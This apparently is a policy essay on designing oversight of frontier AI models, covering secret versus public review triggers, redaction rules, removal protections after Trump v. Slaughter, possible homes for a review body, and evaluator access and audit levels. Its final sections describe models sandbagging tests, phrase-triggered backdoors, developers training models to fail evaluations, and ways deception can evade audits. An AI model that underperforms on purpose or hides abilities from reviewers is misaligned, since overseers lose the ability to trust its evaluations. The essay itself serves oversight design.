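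The secret opinion became more important when Section 702 lapsed in June, because a large surveillance programme now depends on it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that surveillance can continue until the court's yearly approval runs out in March 2027. The public still cannot read the opinion, and on 24 November EPIC, a privacy organisation, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act.

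The Director of National Intelligence oversees the agencies that the court criticised and also controls the publication of that criticism. The section of the statute that sets the deadline includes no penalty for missing it. De Mooy suggests stronger rules for AI reviews. Officials who failed to report on time would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and if they kept failing, the review scheme would expire unless legislators renewed it. A designer could also have the body publish its own unclassified summary on the due date, removing a passage only if someone persuades it to. Only the government can declassify a secret, but it has much less to withhold if the body leaves classified facts out of the summary.

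### Public triggers and secret tests

De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release, and that some technical detail should stay classified, but she objects to keeping secret what triggers a review. Under her proposal, officials would publish the kinds of capability that bring a model under review, the standard of evidence and the process by which the NSA director decides. Developers should be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether it will face review.

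Her precedent is export control. For decades the US government has published technical limits, such as encryption key length or computer performance, while classifying the methods it uses to assess products. A company could compare its product with the published limit and know its obligations without learning what the government's codebreakers could do.

Publishing a limit gives companies a reason to stop just below it, but this hardly matters with encryption keys. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. US controls on common symmetric ciphers start above 56 bits. If a company stays at 56 bits to avoid the controls, a well-equipped agency can break its encryption by trying every key, and the government was willing to see such products exported.

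The usual public trigger for AI, the amount of computation used in training, does not have this property. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and several American proposals use 10²⁶. A developer planning a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations could cut it to 0.9 × 10²⁶, fall below the American threshold, and recover the lost ability with a more efficient algorithm or further training afterwards. De Mooy raises these objections herself. California's SB 53 addresses further training by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but no method of counting can correct for better algorithms.

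A trigger based on capability, such as "can break into a small company's network without human help", is closer to the actual danger. But capability, unlike the length of a key, has to be tested, and a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to fail them. Publishing the trigger does not reveal those tasks, so this risk justifies keeping the test method secret but not the trigger.

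De Mooy would therefore use a public threshold only as an "administrative screen", supplemented by dangerous-capability evaluations, checks for important changes after training, and a power to update the criteria. The scheme would be harder to game if reviewers could also choose to review a model below the threshold, since the developer with the 0.9 × 10²⁶ run would gain little by staying under it. That power would restore some of the official discretion that De Mooy wants to limit. The body could reduce this problem by announcing each such case and giving its reasons.

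A secret threshold doesn't prevent gaming either. The 2026 executive order lets developers ask whether a model under development counts as covered. A company that asked about three successive versions and was told no, no and yes would know that the threshold lay between the second and the third. Secrecy hides the threshold best from the public and from companies outside the scheme, who have the least opportunity to exploit it. The case for a public threshold is therefore strong, provided the body keeps its test tasks secret and can examine models that fall below the threshold.

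### Redacted reports and confidential filings

Two American states and the European Union faced the same choice when they wrote rules for developers. All three combine a public document with a confidential one, but they divide the information between the two differently.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires a large developer to publish its safety framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any third-party evaluators. The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and it must keep the unredacted text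 for five years.

Readers of a Californian report can therefore see that something has been removed and the reason given for removing it. This discourages a company from citing "public safety" to hide a commercial embarrassment, because the attorney general might later compare the stated reason with the full text. But the law doesn't require the developer to send it to officials at publication, so nobody in government routinely checks whether the stated reasons are true.

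SB 53 does require some confidential filings. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public-records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised, combined summary of incidents each year. The filings partly close the gap in the federal framework, which begins only when a developer plans a release. However, the developer still writes the risk summaries and decides what goes into them.

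The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 gave officials a stronger right to see redacted material. It required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and, on request, to show the attorney general and the state's homeland security division a version with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, keeps the original 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The June 2025 clause is still worth copying when designing a review body, because it lets officials compare the public and private versions without waiting for an investigation.

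Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model that poses a systemic risk. They may redact these documents only where national security law requires it. They have to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

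A European official may therefore know much more than a Californian one about why a developer considers its model safe, while the European public may know less than the Californian public. The European arrangement suits a closed review body better, because a reviewer can do little with a document that the developer has already censored. The Californian rule on redactions suits the public version. A designer could combine them by requiring the developer to file the full report with the body and publish a copy that labels every redaction. In California and under the EU code, the developer first decides what to withhold. The body could improve on that by checking each redaction against the full text and restoring any passage whose label is false.

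### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

The announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography shows how some layers can be disclosed without others. The announcement did not come out of a formal review, so no reviewer published three of the layers (the legal basis, the trigger and statistics). The companies disclosed the other layers to different degrees.

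Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that the findings exist but described them only in outline. They ruled out an immediate threat and said that the weaknesses are mathematical and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attack by quantum computers (Alspach 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*). They withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms, but announced that they plan to move to the newer standards themselves. A bank can act on this because it knows which standards to adopt, even if it does not know which of its present systems is weakest.

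Anthropic had treated earlier discoveries differently. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in production, so attackers gained nothing they could use immediately. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, so publishing the method would likely do more harm. Given that difference, Anthropic could reasonably publish its methods in July and withhold them in December.

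Officials disclosed part of the December story before the companies did. On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse declined to identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA. The companies issued their statement two days later, and Constantin connected it to the NSA's warning.

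Whitehouse's confirmation makes it unlikely that the companies invented or greatly exaggerated a discovery to advertise their models. He works for a government agency that has expert cryptographers and does not raise money from investors, and he publicly called the discovery valid. But he spoke of one discovery, and the companies later described separate findings, so outsiders cannot be sure he vouched for both. His remarks also do not show how severe the weakness is or how much of the work the models did.

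The strength of the confirmation depends on whether the British agency checked the mathematics itself. Whitehouse said that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. If the agency ran its own check, would always confirm a real finding and would wrongly confirm a false one 5 per cent of the time, an outsider who had thought there was an even chance that the finding was real should become about 95 per cent confident (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95). If it only repeated the NSA's conclusion, it would have confirmed the finding whether or not it was real, so its statement should not make the outsider any more confident. The agency could have settled this by saying in one sentence how it had checked, without naming an algorithm.

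The same agency commented that week on other Anthropic research, a theoretical quantum attack that the company had published on 30 November. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the agency's advice that organisations should keep to their existing timetables for changing their encryption. Any cryptographer could read that research and dispute the agency's judgement, whereas the public has to take the agency's word about the secret discovery.

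The companies could offer stronger evidence without publishing a method. They could post a digital fingerprint of their technical papers now and release the papers once defenders have replaced the weak systems. Readers could then check that the companies had not changed their findings, although the fingerprint would not show that the findings were correct. To test the findings, outsiders could create a secret key and challenge a company to recover it. The test would reveal which algorithm was weak, so the company might have to run it in front of a few cleared experts.

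The challenge would work only for some attacks. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that a complete attack that runs in a few hours is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. An attack that speeds up codebreaking but is still too slow to finish is much harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof of it, but human experts often still have to decide whether the theorem means what its authors think it means.

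## Choosing where the body sits and who can dismiss its members

A review body with good publication rules still needs members in office to approve what it publishes. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the four serving members of the privacy board (PCLOB), which left it unable to vote. The board had the access to secrets that an AI review body would want, so its record before and after the removals is a fair test of how useful that access is when the president can dismiss the reviewers.

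### PCLOB with and without a quorum

Congress set up the board inside the White House in 2004 and rebuilt it as a separate agency in 2007. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They serve six-year terms and may stay for up to a year after a term expires, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The board needs three members for a quorum.

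The privacy board was weak even before 2025. According to *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, a Biden-era essay in Just Security, it had 25 staff at the end of 2023, only one of them identified as a technologist. Its budget that year was $12.3 million, against $149 million for the Justice Department's inspector general. Only the chair worked full-time, just one member had ever served a full six years, and the board had often lacked a quorum. In total, it had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-ups.

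In January 2014 the privacy board reported on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Three of its five members concluded that the law the government relied on did not authorise the programme, and they recommended ending it. The other two disagreed with the legal conclusion. Unlike any outside critic, the board could check the government's claimed successes against classified files, and it found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. The board had no power to stop the programme, but Congress ended it the following year.

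In September 2023 the board split three to two again, over Section 702. All five members thought the programme valuable. The majority wanted the FISA court to approve searches for Americans' communications, and the chair, Franklin (2023), argued in a newspaper article that approval inside an agency was not enough. The two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, disagreed and published their own views. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024 without requiring court approval. The published split was still useful to outsiders. Because both sides had read the same classified material, a reader could infer that they disagreed mainly about how much protection Americans needed and how much intelligence would be lost by providing it.

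Nobody could dissent from the next report, which staff issued on 2 April 2026, when Williams was the only member left. They had begun it in December 2024, while the board still had a quorum. According to a footnote in PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), no board with a quorum had voted on the report or approved it. The board published it under an October 2024 policy that allows staff reports when there are too few members to vote.

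The staff concluded that Section 702 was one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and had robust privacy protections. In 2025, 63 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief contained Section 702 information reported by the NSA, up from 59 per cent in 2024. From 2021 to 2024 the NSA and the FBI followed the rules on choosing targets at least 99.8 per cent of the time, according to government assessments that the staff cited. The staff judged that the 2024 reforms had so far improved privacy and compliance. But they worried that FBI employees now ran too few searches for Americans' communications, partly because they feared punishment for mistakes, and that the bureau could miss threats as a result.

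Critics attacked the board's report at once. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union called it the product of one member "hostile to civil liberties concerns". Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "BethCLOB report". A board spokesperson replied that professional staff had written it under rules adopted by the full board. The staff could also cite the FISA court and the Justice Department's inspector general, which had both found in 2025 that the FBI's searches had improved.

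The 2026 report's facts may well be right, but its emphasis is far from that of the 2023 majority, which wanted more checks on these searches. Williams was in the minority then. A reader cannot tell how much of the change came from better conduct at the FBI and how much from the removal of the members who had worried about that conduct.

### The LeBlanc case

On 21 January 2025 a White House personnel official emailed two of the board's three Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and told them to resign within two days or lose their posts. Trump had nominated both in his first term. They refused, and sued after the White House dismissed them. Franklin, the third Democrat, also lost her seat but did not join the lawsuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* quotes LeBlanc and Felten's complaint, which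 alleged that the dismissals would deny the board a quorum and "starve Congress of the information it needs".

The law that created PCLOB does not mention removing members. But in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the president needed a good reason to dismiss them, and ordered the board to take both men back. His *Memorandum Opinion* calls PCLOB "an independent, nonpartisan board of experts", and Walton inferred the protection from that design.

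The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, suspended his order on 1 July. *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) starts from the rule that the president can normally dismiss senior officers who answer only to him. Congress must use very clear language to limit that power, and it had written no limit into PCLOB's statute. Courts have sometimes read a limit into a silent statute, but only for bodies that judge cases. PCLOB analyses and advises, so the panel thought the government would probably win.

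Both sides could draw on the board's history. The Justice Department found it implausible that Congress had created a removal restriction when it rewrote the statute in 2007, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). Yet the rewrite deleted a sentence in the 2004 law that said members served at the president's pleasure, and it is hard to see why Congress would do that if it wanted nothing to change. The courts would not have had to guess if the 2007 law had stated whether the president could remove members at will. Anybody drafting a statute for an AI review body should include a sentence that does so.

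### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold (Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025)) because the Supreme Court had agreed to decide a larger question in a case over Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law allowed removal of a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that restriction in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

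On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so an officer who uses part of that power must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss the officer at will. It counted the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue them in federal court as executive power. The dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that independent agencies had existed since 1887.

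The majority did not define the limits of executive power, so it remains unclear whether the ruling covers a purely advisory body. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) cites a passage accepting that some offices may carry no executive power at all. The Court also left aside specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, and left open the possibility that legislative-branch agencies fall outside the rule. In a companion case, *Trump v. Cook*, it left a Federal Reserve governor in office because of the institution's unusual history.

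An advisory board has a reasonable argument for protecting its members from dismissal, since it cannot give anyone orders. But PCLOB is in the executive branch, and the appeals court has already described its members as senior officers who report only to the president. Deciding cases may not protect a board's members much either. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports that, the day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which rules on federal employees' disputes. That refusal sets no precedent, but it left the dismissal in place.

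A court may decide PCLOB's own case without answering the constitutional question, by holding that Congress never protected the members from dismissal. On 13 November 2026, James was still urging the judges to protect the board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026). Birle reports in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (2026) that an appeals panel considered removals from two little-known boards four days later. PCLOB was probably one of them, and no ruling was known by early December.

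Even a complete victory would no longer give the board a quorum. Felten's term had expired, and his extra year ran out in January 2026. LeBlanc could serve until January 2028, but he and Williams would be one member short. The president would still have to nominate a third member, and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee.

*Slaughter* makes it hard to give an AI review board both power over developers and protection from dismissal. A board that could block a model's release would be acting against a private company, and the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will. A board that only tested models and reported its findings would have a better chance of keeping legal limits on dismissal, though forcing a developer to hand over its model might still count as executive power. PCLOB relies on the Attorney General to issue its subpoenas. An AI body could rely on a department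 in the same way, but the department could then keep evidence from it by refusing to issue subpoenas.

Congress can still use procedure to limit a president's control. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules and supermajority votes, which would stop a president from running a commission through one or two loyal members. These rules work well for a regulator, whose opponents fear that it will act, but they can backfire for a watchdog, because an administration can silence it by leaving its seats empty. A statute for an AI body should therefore specify what happens if the body loses its quorum. For instance, staff could keep their access and publish test results, while any remaining member could publish only a signed personal view. No developer should be able to claim that a board without a quorum had approved its model.

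### The dismissal of the inspectors general

The president may dismiss inspectors general for any reason, but since 2022 Congress has required the president to give it 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation. On 24 January 2025, the day after the deadline in the PCLOB emails, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress either. *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025) describes the PCLOB removals as part of these wider dismissals.

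Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes held that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate the eight, because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. Liberal Currents' *Guardrails for Democracy* calls the mass dismissals retaliatory and proposes stronger statutory protection that would not require a constitutional amendment or the Supreme Court to change its position.

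On Judge Reyes's reasoning, the notice rule entitled inspectors general to about 30 more days in office and a written explanation. That would help little with a two-year investigation, but it could help an AI reviewer more, since the 2026 executive order provides for at most 30 days of government access. A reviewer under notice could finish the current case and deliver the result to Congress. However, the rule would need an enforceable remedy, such as continued access to the files until the 30 days had passed. The Congressional Research Service also notes that *Slaughter* raises doubts about how far Congress may regulate the removal of more junior officials.

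### Six possible homes for AI review

The table compares six places to put a review body. The entry for a court is based on the FISA court, and the entry for an arm of Congress is based on the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Home | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who holds clearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Chief Justice, from sitting judges | Congress | Congress, by impeachment | Judges need none; staff and outside experts do |
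| Executive board | President, with the Senate's consent | Congress | President, probably at will | Members and staff |
| Arm of Congress | President, from a list drawn up by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent | Congress | Congress | Staff |
| Federally funded research centre | The organisation that runs the centre | Sponsoring agency | The organisation; the sponsor can end the contract | The centre's staff |
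| Industry body | Its board and member companies | Developers | Its board; the supervising agency in serious cases | A small cleared group |
| Licensed verifier | Its owners, under a government licence | Developers | Its owners; the government can revoke the licence | Selected staff |

The last column matters as much as the fourth. In every row the executive branch grants the clearances, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have been very reluctant to question its reasons for refusing or withdrawing one. An administration that cannot dismiss a reviewer may therefore still be able to deny them access to the files. Judges are the main exception, because their office entitles them to see classified evidence. For other reviewers, Congress could require a written explanation to its intelligence committees whenever one is denied access, and could have a cleared deputy ready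 to take over.

#### A court

Judges are also the hardest to dismiss, because they hold their posts for life and *Slaughter* does not apply to them. But Chin's *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* describes the FISA court as an anomaly among federal courts because its proceedings are one-sided. Even that court has a statute to apply and an application to grant or refuse. An AI court would have neither under the 2026 executive order, which disclaims any licensing power. Congress would first have to require approval for some models and define when a judge should give it. A court would then be a good place to settle disputes over whether a developer had met that standard, but not to design and run the tests.

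#### An executive board, or PCLOB itself

The Just Security essay proposed either widening PCLOB's remit or creating a new board modelled on it. The board would have reviewed national security agencies' own use of AI, for example in surveillance or vetting travellers. The proposal responded to a gap in White House guidance, which required safeguards for most federal uses of AI but exempted national security systems.

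Its suggestions about resources would also suit a frontier-model reviewer. Every member would work full-time, some would be experts in machine learning, and the board could appoint a committee of outside specialists and offer salaries high enough to attract engineers. If a system's risks outweighed the need for it, the board could recommend that the agency stop using it. The essay emphasizes independence and describes six-year terms as "about right", but it proposes no removal clause, which since January 2025 has looked like its most serious omission.

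PCLOB would also need a new mandate to review a developer's model, because its current one covers counterterrorism, and testing whether a commercial model can break into a small company's network falls well outside that.

#### An arm of Congress

The head of the GAO serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress, through impeachment or a joint resolution. A similar office for AI would be better placed than an executive board to report something the administration disliked. But it could not decide whether a model goes on sale, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

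Placing an AI office in Congress might not protect it from the president either. The administration has asked the appeals court in Washington to let it remove Shira Perlmutter, who leads the Library of Congress's Copyright Office (Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*). The Copyright Office regulates private parties, so it is easier to classify as executive than an office that only audits. A congressional AI office should therefore audit and not regulate. Its funding would also depend on the majority in Congress.

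#### A federally funded research centre

The US government pays private organisations to run research centres that do long-term technical work for a sponsoring agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes that the Defense Department designate some of these centres as outside assessors under the executive order. It names centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University.

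It objects that the NSA director currently both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision, as they do when the government authorises cloud-computing services after an outside assessment.

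This is probably the quickest of the six to set up, and it deals well with the developers' influence but much less well with the government's. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose and pay the assessors, so a centre that kept finding fault with the NSA's benchmark would be criticising part of its own sponsor.

A different sponsor would help. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new Commerce Department centre that could recruit from the same pool as the AI companies while staying independent of commercial interests. The president would still control both departments, but the Commerce centre would have no stake in defending the NSA's test. A contract of at least five years that required a published reason for ending it early would make it harder to punish the centre for a bad result.

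#### An industry body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American stockbrokers fund FINRA, which oversees them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States. Within days, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

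These three writers, two of them former senior AI officials at the NSA and at CAISI's parent institute, regard the FINRA model as reasonable but unfinished. They worry mainly about funding, because banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and the ratings proved far too generous. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber those from industry, but a governor who counts as public can still acquire conflicts of interest. The writers therefore want neutral sources to fund the standards, developers to pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions to run the evaluations. Agreements would tie the developers' funding to access for several years, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its funding or access after a bad result.

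Secrecy is a harder problem for this model. Nguyen and colleagues observe that FINRA has never had to guard a finding that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every leading AI model would also be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose a small cleared group inside the intelligence agencies that would pass on information about threats but not write the tests. The body would also need to agree in advance which findings would be public, which would go only to the developer and which would be classified.

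Supervision would be less independent than it looks from the FINRA comparison. After *Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss the SEC's commissioners at will, and so would indirectly control the supervisor. The supervisor would also have to stay involved. In 2024 the appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not use government power unchecked. An industry body that wanted to bar a model from sale would probably face the same objection.

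#### Licensed private verifiers

The government could license several competing private bodies instead of relying on one industry body. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers choose whether to submit to a licensed body. Developers that meet the body's heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause with their models. Ball expects competition to reveal better methods, and argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly.

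Developers who choose their own verifier may pick the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), goes further. It would grant developers no immunity. In the first phase, only government examiners would examine developers, because no healthy market of verifiers exists. In the second, the government and one accredited verifier of the developer's choice would both examine the developer. In the third, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. The government would keep doing some examinations itself, and only it could grant or revoke licences.

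Using two verifiers helps the government spot leniency. Suppose the chosen verifier runs the five-machine test 20 times and reports no successes, while the assigned one reports seven in 20. If both had run the same test equally well, all seven successes would go to one verifier less than 1% of the time. Under ARI's plan, a marked difference like this prompts a review, and a verifier that acted in bad faith could lose its licence.

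ARI also wants developers' fees to pass through a fund that the regulator runs, with a cap on the share of a verifier's income that can come from any one developer. The fund helps because developers no longer pay the verifier directly. The cap may be hard to meet. With a cap of 20 per cent, for example, a verifier funded entirely by developers would need at least five clients, and CAISI had agreements with only five developers in May 2026. There may be too few frontier companies to support several verifiers that can each afford to lose a client.

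### Separating the finding from the decision

A serious argument for letting a president dismiss reviewers is that voters need to know whom to blame if a model helps someone shut down a hospital, and they cannot vote out an independent expert. The D.C. Circuit made this point more generally in the PCLOB case, writing that protecting officials from dismissal by the president cuts a link between the people and the leader they elected.

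The argument applies much better to the decision about a release than to the test result. An elected government should answer for deciding whether a model's benefits justify its risks, because that is a political choice. The test result is a matter of fact, such as whether the model reached the fifth machine in seven of 20 attempts, and should not change with the administration.

A designer could therefore give testing and decision-making to different bodies. A congressional office, or a research centre whose sponsor is not the NSA, would run the tests and report the results, with no power over the developer. An official whom the president can dismiss would decide what to do under whatever licensing law Congress had passed, and would have to record the reasons for any departure from the report. A hostile administration could still attack the clearances and funding the testers need, but it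 could no longer get a more convenient test result just by replacing the official who makes the decision.

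## Giving reviewers access to the model and the test record

Separating the testers from the official who makes the decision protects the results from political pressure, but the results still depend on what the testers could see. If a developer gives reviewers access to its model for a week, with the safety filters on and no documents, even an honest reviewer can write a reassuring report.

Developers tend to treat outside testing as a supplement to their own. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes third-party assessments in "appropriate contexts" as a way to confirm a company's safety claims, add an independent method and bring in extra expertise. A closed review body has a harder job because the public cannot check its work. It must be able to disagree with the developer and have the evidence to support its position.

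### What each kind of access reveals

Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed all 20 runs of the five-machine test. The model may lack the ability, but a safety filter may have blocked its attempts, the testers may have prompted it badly, the model may have held back, or the developer may have left out some successful runs.

A reviewer with only a customer's access to the released model can repeat the test but cannot interpret a failure, because a model that refuses to attack gets the same score as one that can't. Query limits may also leave too few runs for a useful estimate. This kind of review can begin only after release, when any danger has already reached the public.

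Reviewers can avoid much of this confusion if they get access, before release, to a version with reduced safeguards. The developer can switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers, and supply a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse. If that version reaches the fifth machine in seven of 20 runs and the filtered one never does, the model has the ability and only the safeguards keep it from users. Charnock and colleagues warn that some developers report only the results with safeguards on, which makes a model look safer than it will be once somebody bypasses those safeguards.

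Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A reviewer can often tell from this text whether the model failed to find a way into the next machine or chose not to try. The text would also help a reviewer spot a false positive, like the one caused by the password left in a readable file. However, the written reasoning may not be what actually caused the model's actions.

Reviewers can estimate rare behaviour much better if they can read the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Suppose an attack depends on one command of three tokens, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 10 per cent. It will produce the command about once in 1,000 attempts (0.1³), so a reviewer who samples it 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the command (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A reviewer with the probabilities can calculate the risk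 directly. The probabilities help less with a two-hour break-in, which could succeed by many different routes.

Letting reviewers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen examples, helps them find hidden abilities. If training on a few sample break-ins raises the model's score from zero to 40 per cent, it probably had most of the skill already. If the training used thousands of examples, the reviewer might simply have taught it the skill.

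The deepest technical access covers the model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) and its gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output). Reviewers can use them to look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or a backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase). Researchers have mostly demonstrated these methods on models that anyone can download. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues reported that no outside evaluator had yet tried full access of this kind on a closed model.

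None of this would necessarily reveal that the developer had trained the model to fail the test. It also might not reveal that the training data had included the five-machine network with its solution, which would make the score overstate the model's general ability. To rule out both problems, a reviewer needs to know which topics the developer excluded from training and how much hacking material it left in, and ideally should be able to search the data.

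Other mistakes can only be found in a company's files or by talking to its staff. Internal reports and full transcripts can reveal a badly designed test or a selective choice of runs, and an engineer may mention that the team skipped a check to meet a deadline. Evaluators have often received much less. In one case that Charnock and colleagues cite, OpenAI assured the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance has some value, because a company that gives a false one has lied rather than just kept quiet, but the evaluator cannot check it.

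Charnock and colleagues drew up their scheme from published evaluation reports, existing standards, research on open models and discussions with experts. They group the kinds of access into three levels:

- AL1 gives evaluators queries to several versions of the model, including one without refusals, along with its written reasoning and basic information. It suits minor updates.
- AL2 adds token probabilities, fine-tuning and a detailed account of the developer's own tests. It suits models with a significant jump in ability.
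- AL3 adds full access to the model's internals, internal reports and transcripts. It suits cases where the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

They think companies could offer AL2 today without much risk. By their reasoning, a closed body whose finding could hold up a release would need AL3, which no company was publicly known to have given anyone. They relied on public information, so companies may have given more access in private. They also point out that one kind of access cannot simply replace another. A reviewer who has read every training document but can only query the model may still miss a backdoor.

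### How much confidence an audit can support

An accurate test of one model can still mislead reviewers about the company, which may be running a more dangerous model internally or may change the tested model after the reviewer leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies, drawing on practice in finance, aviation, food safety and security testing. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

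| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | What they can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of results | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
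| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and records, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

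Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Several of them work for organisations that test or audit models and would gain from more auditing, but they are candid about how little an AAL-1 audit can establish. Their sample conclusion for that level is that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A hurried official could easily take that to mean the system can't assist with them, so a closed body should state the level of assurance next to every finding it publishes.

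AAL-2 would be a sensible target for such a body, but it takes months, and the 2026 US executive order allows at most 30 days. It is also expensive. The renamed CAISI has a budget of $10 million, which would pay for ten audits at most, and only if the agency did nothing else.

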